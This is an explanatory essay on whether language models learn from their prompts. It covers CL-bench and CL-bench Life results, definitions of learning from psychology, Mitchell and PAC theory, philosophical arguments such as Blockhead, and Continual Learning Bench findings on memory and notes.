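In one task, the model works from the software documentation of an imaginary drone delivery company. A user wants a drone to carry hazardous goods in gusty wind and asks for a function that bypasses the safety checks. No such function exists, and the model's instructions are to refuse unsafe requests and offer a safe alternative. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused, but its alternative left out a compulsory request for airspace and did not specify which drone to send or where. The model met two of the four requirements,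 so it failed the task.

Most CL-bench tasks give the model material that states the rules, then a question about a particular case. Only the last of the benchmark's four categories requires models to discover something that is not stated.

| Category | Typical material | Average input, in tokens | Solved by GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | The law of a fictional country | 8,300 | 25.3% |
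| Rule systems | A new game or programming language | 12,200 | 23.7% |
| Procedures | A product manual | 8,500 | 23.8% |
| Discovery and simulation | Measurements, records or a simulated world | 16,700 | 18.1% |

The ten models averaged 11.8% in the last category, about six points lower than in the other categories. Dou and colleagues conclude that models find it harder to discover a law in data than to apply one they have been given.

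The evidence for this is mixed. The last category has the longest inputs, and CL-bench scores are lower on longer inputs. Most models solved roughly 25 to 35% of tasks with up to 4,000 tokens of material, but only 5 to 10% of those with more than 32,000. The category also combines quite different tasks. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of those based on experimental data, well above its overall score, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 26.9%. Tasks based on observational records and simulated environments lowered the average, and acting in a simulated environment is different from inferring a law from measurements. Tasks with stated rules could also be hard, and most models solved fewer than 15% of those built on new mathematical systems.

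The tasks in this category do not always involve a new law. One uses textbook physics. It gives the positions of an electron spiralling through a magnetic field and asks for the angle at which the electron entered. GPT-5.2 calculated the angle correctly but failed the task because it did not explain its assumption about the field's direction or give the units of the positions.

That failure points to a more general problem with the scores. If a model met each of 17 requirements 92% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would solve only about 24% of the tasks, close to GPT-5.1's actual result. Some requirements concern the form of the answer, and more than a third of GPT-5.1's failures included a formatting error. A score of 23.7% is therefore compatible with a model having learned most of what it needed from the material. But form wasn't the main problem. More than half of the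 failures involved overlooking something in the material, and more than 60% involved misapplying it. (One failure could have several causes.)

Dou and colleagues did not test people. The experts who wrote the material already know it, and others might lack the background to follow it, so it's unclear how well a careful human reader would do under the same all-or-nothing scoring.

Newer models have passed GPT-5.1, but not by much. GPT-5.4 took the lead in May 2026 with 27.9% at its highest reasoning setting, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). Tencent, which created CL-bench with Fudan University, published a comparison that July. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 24.8% in it and Tencent's Hy3 scored 23.8%, according to 字母榜's Chinese-language article *混元3正式版拿了高分，腾讯全家桶可以放心用了* (2026). These models all came out before the strongest ones of late 2026.

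*CL-bench Life* (2026), a companion test with 405 tasks, uses messy records from everyday life instead of manuals and rulebooks. In one task, the model is given a long group chat about a book club dinner, in which the date and restaurant keep changing, and must work out what the group finally decided and who was coming. In another, it is given exercise logs from before and after an injury and must work out which muscles lost the most strength.

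The best of the ten models first tested, GPT-5.4, solved 19.3% of these tasks, and the average was 13.8%. BestHub's *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Your Daily Life?* reports that GPT-5.5 later reached 22.2%. It adds that every model scored higher when answers that met only some of the requirements counted as correct, but the ranking stayed much the same. The scores had no strong relation to the amount of material, so length explains less here than in the original test. In group chats, models often confused one person with another.

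## Whether it counts as learning

People can agree on all of a model's test scores and still disagree about whether it has learned from its prompt, because they define learning differently. Psychologists usually look for a lasting change, and computer scientists usually for better performance. Examples in a prompt often improve performance, but the improvement ends when the user deletes the examples.

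### Three definitions

Psychology textbooks commonly define learning as a lasting change in behaviour, or in the capacity for it, that results from experience. The word "lasting" excludes temporary changes in behaviour, such as those caused by tiredness or alcohol. By this definition, a few-shot prompt teaches the model nothing, because the change it produces doesn't last. Similarly, a toddler who picks the right object but forgets its name within five minutes hasn't learned the name.

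De Wynter, who argues that in-context learning is learning, cites Dale Schunk's textbook for a definition of learning as the ability to behave in a given way based on experience. But Schunk's own definition also requires the change to be enduring. De Wynter's paraphrase omits this condition, the only one that prompting fails. De Wynter acknowledges that cognitive theories of learning also measure retention, but excludes theories that require a learner to store knowledge and retrieve it after any length of time, because prompting doesn't work that way.

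The best-known definition of learning in computer science comes from Tom Mitchell's 1997 textbook *Machine Learning*. A program learns from experience if its performance on some class of tasks, by some measure, improves with that experience. The definition doesn't require the improvement to last. By this standard, GPT-3 learned from several examples on LAMBADA but not from one, and it learned almost nothing from a hundred examples of reversed words.

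Mitchell's definition is broad enough that a model could ignore the pairing of inputs and labels and still count as having learned, because examples with random labels also raised scores in Min and colleagues' experiments. The definition also doesn't specify whether the "program" is the weights alone, which perform no better than before, or the weights together with the prompt, which perform better.

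A third definition, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, comes from Leslie Valiant's work in 1984. A learner receives randomly drawn examples and produces a rule for labelling new inputs from the same source. The rule is approximately correct if its error rate is at most ε. Since an unlucky draw can mislead any learner, the definition requires success only with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

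P(error ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, the learner must have at least a 95% chance of drawing examples that lead it to a rule with 90% accuracy or better. Given enough examples, it must be able to meet any ε and δ above zero, and the number of examples it needs must not grow too fast as ε and δ shrink.

Suppose a learner has 1,000 candidate rules, one of them correct, and picks any rule that fits all its examples. A rule that is wrong more than 10% of the time fits m random examples with a probability below 0.9ᵐ. The chance that at least one such rule fits them all is therefore less than 1,000 × 0.9ᵐ, which falls below 5% at 94 examples. With only ten candidates, 51 examples are enough. These are worst-case figures, but a learner that needs only three or four examples must still start with strong expectations about the rule.

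In few-shot prompting, the learner is the pretrained model, and the rule is the mapping from inputs to answers that the model follows while the examples are in its prompt. The PAC definition doesn't require the rule to be stored in a particular place or to last for a particular time, so prompting can qualify as learning.

### What the formal arguments establish

Wies and colleagues adapted the PAC definition to a model with fixed weights. Some tasks have labels that nobody could predict perfectly, so they compare the model's error with the lowest error any predictor could achieve:

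P(model's error − lowest possible error ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

The same pretrained model must meet the condition for every task in a given class, given enough pretraining text and enough examples in the prompt. Wies and colleagues proved, under stated assumptions, that a model pretrained on a mixture of tasks meets this condition for the tasks in the mixture.

The model therefore learns these tasks by the PAC definition. But Wies and colleagues conclude that it mostly identifies them, because their proof also works when the labels in the prompt are randomly flipped. In their setting, the inputs are enough to identify the task. The PAC condition concerns only errors on new inputs, so a model can meet it either by working out a mapping from the example pairs or by recognising a mapping it already has.

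Their conclusion also depends heavily on the assumption that any two tasks in the mixture differ by a minimum amount, which is more than a single label token can contribute. The theorem therefore doesn't cover two tasks that share the same inputs and differ only in a one-token label, such as ordinary and reversed sentiment. A model would have to use the input-label pairs to distinguish such tasks, so the theorem is no evidence that models can't learn from the pairs. Wies and colleagues leave tasks from outside the pretraining mixture as an open question.

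De Wynter argues formally that a language model with examples in its prompt can be the learner in the PAC definition, because the definition places no limit on how a learner arrives at its rule. Experiments are still needed to show whether a particular model satisfies the definition on a particular task. From such experiments, de Wynter concluded that in-context learning is a weak form of learning.

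The verdict is harsher than the usual PAC definition would justify. De Wynter requires the error to stay low on new inputs from any distribution, whereas Valiant's definition requires this only for inputs from the same distribution as the examples. A model that learns from small mazes and fails on large ones can still be a PAC learner in Valiant's sense. But some of the evidence counts against the models under either definition. On two of the yes-or-no tasks, they did only somewhat better than guessing even with the best type of prompt, and the effect of unfamiliar test items was too small to explain their low scores.

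### Two arguments against calling it learning

One argument is about permanence:

1. Learning is a change in the learner that outlasts the experience that caused it.
2. The only lasting part of a language model is its weights.
3. The examples in a prompt don't change the weights.
4. So the model doesn't learn from them.

The best reply is to ask how long a change has to last to count as learning. Examples at the start of a conversation can still affect a model's fiftieth response. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, regard the boundaries between timescales as somewhat arbitrary. They suggest that we could instead think of a system as continually adapting to a stream of data, with no sharp line between its present context and its past. They add that the line matters in today's models, because a transformer generalises differently from information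 in its context than from information stored in its weights.

A defender of the argument can answer that the examples keep their influence only because the software keeps supplying them. This answer works for anyone who identifies the model with its weights, but not for someone who thinks the learner is the whole running system, including the prompt.

The other argument is about selection:

1. A system learns a task only if it gains an ability it didn't have before.
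2. The examples in a prompt only select among abilities the model has from pretraining.
3. So the model doesn't learn the task.

Experiments have to settle whether examples only select an ability the model already has, and the answer varies by task. For translation into French, that is all they do. The claim is much harder to defend for Kossen and colleagues' test, in which models had to tell which of two researchers had written a private message.

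Some evidence for the argument comes from a test in which de Wynter gave the same kinds of prompts to a small language model with random weights. The model produced gibberish and got nothing right on any of the five tasks, however many examples it had. The ability to use examples therefore depends on pretraining. But people also need prior knowledge to learn from a few examples.

The model may already have had a general ability to tell writers apart, which the examples merely adjusted to these two. But if that counts as selecting rather than learning, so does most of what people call learning. Someone who fits a straight line to data selects one slope and one intercept from all the possible ones, and a learner with a broad enough prior selects its rule in the same way.

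The argument also has a false premise, because facts can be learned as well as abilities. A waiter who finds out that a regular customer drinks decaf has learned a fact about what the customer wants, even though she could already make decaf. Similarly, a model that recognises a translation task has learned which task the user means, without learning to translate.

### The argument from new cases

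The main argument for calling it learning starts from the way teachers test pupils. To find out whether a child has learned long division, a teacher sets sums that weren't in the lesson. Applied to models, the argument runs:

1. A system has learned from examples if they enable it to answer new cases correctly, and it could not have worked out those answers without them.
2. Some language models do this on some tasks.
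3. So some language models learn from examples.

Higher scores with examples in the prompt are not enough to establish that a language model has learned from them. The model may do badly without examples because the prompt is unclear, as Reynolds and McDonell showed with translation. Experiments with private messages and unfamiliar numerical rules provide better evidence of learning, because a model can't get those answers right by recognising the task alone.

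The strongest objection to calling this learning is that a pupil who can do long division only with the textbook open hasn't learned it, and a careful teacher would take the book away. A model with a few-shot prompt is like that pupil, because it has the examples available while it answers. This again raises the question of whether learning has to last, and the disagreement about whether the prompt is part of the learner.

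Lampinen and colleagues defend the word "learning" with a case that has no input-output pairs at all. If a model reads a truly new definition and uses it to answer later questions correctly, they expect most readers to agree that it has learned something. They consider few-shot prompting one part of a broad spectrum, which includes following instructions, playing a role and continuing a series of measurements. On their account, a set of sequences gives rise to in-context learning whenever

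expected error given everything so far < expected error given only the current item and its position.

This covers some very simple cases, such as "Boys who Fred chases feed cats", where the plural "boys" makes "feed" more likely than "feeds" several words later. A harder case is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", where "it" refers to the trophy. If "big" becomes "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. To answer a question about either sentence, a model has to combine several pieces of the earlier text, as it does with examples in a few-shot prompt.

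Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that such a broad definition may seem to make the term empty. They reply that it's a small step from using a new definition to using new facts about unfamiliar characters in a story. But further small steps lead to the words "boys" and "feed", and few people would say that a model learned something from the word "boys". *Nested Learning* (2025) doesn't settle what learning is either, because it defines in-context learning as a model's ability to adapt to a context and learn from it.

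The broad view is more useful for comparing what models can do with new information. Lampinen and colleagues suggest testing whether a model can learn something new, whether it can learn it from different kinds of presentation, and how flexibly it can apply what it learns. For example, a model that has learned a function from pairs of whole numbers might also apply it to letters, or write a program that computes it. Such a model has got more from the examples than one that can only continue the list of pairs.

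In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the philosophers Millière and Buckner say that deployed models don't learn in the conventional machine-learning sense, because their weights are fixed and most have no long-term memory that they can edit. But they add that a model's flexible use of its prompt can be seen as "on-the-fly 'learning' or adaptation" (the quotation marks around "learning" are theirs).

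They describe in-context learning as a form of pattern completion, which doesn't rule out that it's learning. Elsewhere in the paper, they warn against the "Redescription Fallacy", which is to conclude that a system lacks an ability because its workings can be described in humbler terms. For example, a piano is a set of hammers striking strings, yet it produces harmony. Similarly, anyone who says that a model is "only completing a pattern" still has to show that completing this kind of pattern can't be learning.

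### Amnesia, a lookup table and a notebook

Imagine a man with severe amnesia who spends an afternoon on a sliding-tile puzzle. By evening he can solve it from any starting position in two minutes. The next morning he doesn't recognise the puzzle and is as slow as he was at first. (Real amnesia can have the opposite effect. Henry Molaison, a famous patient, got better over several days at drawing while looking in a mirror, without remembering that he had done it before.)

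Most people would say the man learned to solve the puzzle and then forgot how. If they're right, learning doesn't have to be permanent, and the argument from permanence needs a weaker premise, such as that the change must last for a while after the examples are gone.

A chatbot seems to fail even this weaker test, because it still has the examples in its input when it answers, while the man in the evening relies on what he retained from his earlier attempts. But Hendel and colleagues' task vectors make this difference less clear, because they still worked without the examples. The model had formed something that could be used after the examples were gone, although ordinary chat software does not use it after the conversation.

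A lookup table that listed every possible prompt with the right answer beside it would resemble a thought experiment that the philosopher Ned Block published in 1981, now known as "Blockhead". In it, a machine converses like a person by retrieving answers that a large team wrote in advance. According to Millière and Buckner, philosophers generally agree that such a machine would not be intelligent.

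The table would pass the tests of Mitchell and Valiant, because with more examples in the prompt, the software would look up a different entry and its answers to new cases would improve. It would also satisfy the definition from Garg and colleagues, which *TabPFN* (2025) sets out. In that definition, a model is a fixed mapping from prompts to answers, and it has learned a class of functions in context if its average error is small enough. Still, it seems wrong to say that the table learns anything, because whoever filled it in had already worked out the answers from the examples.

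If the table doesn't learn, learning depends on how a system produces its answers as well as on how good they are. A language model is also a fixed mapping from prompts to probabilities, but it can't be a table of this kind. For rules that turn one string of eight bits into another, a prompt with ten examples and a new input contains 168 bits, so the table would need 2¹⁶⁸ entries, more than there are atoms in the Earth. A network that succeeds on such prompts must compute its answers from the examples, at least in part. Akyürek and colleagues found traces of such a computation in a network's activations.

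Copying from the training data is a more realistic worry than a complete lookup table. Millière and Buckner propose treating Blockhead as a null hypothesis, to be rejected only if the evidence requires it. They think language models can reproduce long passages from their training data but can also blend patterns into something new.

The third case is an ordinary product feature. A user tells a chatbot to write the day before the month, the chatbot saves a note, and the software inserts the note into every later prompt. A week later the chatbot still writes dates that way, though its weights haven't changed. In this system the notes last as well as the weights. The two together have changed in a lasting way because of experience, which meets the psychological definition of learning.

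Writing a phone number in a diary isn't the same as learning it, since the number is useful only for calling that one person. But notes on how to do a job might improve the chatbot's work on problems it hasn't seen, and researchers can measure whether they do.

### What current systems keep from one task to the next

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tested whether AI systems get better over a series of related problems. They presented the benchmark at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. (It is separate from Dou and colleagues' CL-bench, despite the similar name.)

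One of its six tasks consists of 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The system may run up to 15 exploratory searches per question, and a correct answer scores more if the system used fewer searches. The database has quirks that no model could know from pretraining. For example, it lists prices for electronics in cents and other prices in dollars. A system that remembers this can answer later questions with fewer searches. After question 20 the database changes, and some of what the system has found out is no longer true.

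A strong model might score well without remembering anything, so Asawa and colleagues also ran each system on every problem with no access to the earlier ones. They define the gain as

(score with history − score without history) / (maximum score − score without history).

If a system scores 0.40 without its history and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, it gains 0.15 of a possible 0.60, or 25%. This is close to the best average gain of any system tested.

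They compared several ways of carrying experience forward. The simplest was to keep the whole history in the prompt. Another was to have the model maintain its own notes, like the chatbot in the example about dates.

| Model | Gain with whole history in the prompt | Gain with its own notes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% |

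All three models did better with notes than with no history, so notes can produce a lasting improvement on new problems. But for Claude and GPT-5.4, the notes were less useful than the full history. For Gemini, the difference between the two was within the margin of error.

Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the history outperforms systems built to manage memory, though this holds in most of their comparisons, not all. With GPT-5.4, a program called Mem0, which extracts memories and retrieves the most relevant ones, gained 20.2%, practically the same as keeping everything. ACE, which maintains a "playbook" of lessons, gained only 8.6% and cost more to run than any other system.

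The gain also varied widely between tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history improved most clearly at forecasting furniture sales and at tracking which radio channels were in use. Keeping records helps in both tasks. A radio transmitter can go silent for a long time, so a system does better if it remembers which transmitters it has detected. In the sales task, a system's files carry over from year to year, so it can accumulate data and fit an ordinary statistical model. Some of the improvement there may come from those files rather than from anything the language model retained in its prompt.

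The same system gained very little at poker, although its opponents played by fixed rules and one of them never folded. It also gained little from a series of medical studies that used different names for the same variables and recruited unrepresentative patients. To do well, a system had to combine the studies into one account of the disease without feedback on its answers, and none of the systems managed this.

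Asawa and colleagues also split the gain into two parts. The first was how well a system did at the start of a new phase, such as on the first question after the database changed, when it could rely only on earlier experience. The second was how much it improved within each phase, once it had feedback on the new conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with notes carried over the most from earlier phases but adapted less well to new information. GPT-5.4 with its full history adapted within a phase but carried over almost nothing to the next. Systems also kept relying on mistaken early conclusions after feedback had shown that their answers were wrong.

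These results are for models from the first half of 2026, and the sequences were at most 120 problems long. *MemoryBench* (2025) similarly found that earlier systems with memory made poor use of feedback from simulated users. Asawa and colleagues did not test any method that updates a model's weights as it works, so their benchmark doesn't yet show whether such a method would retain more than a prompt or a set of notes.
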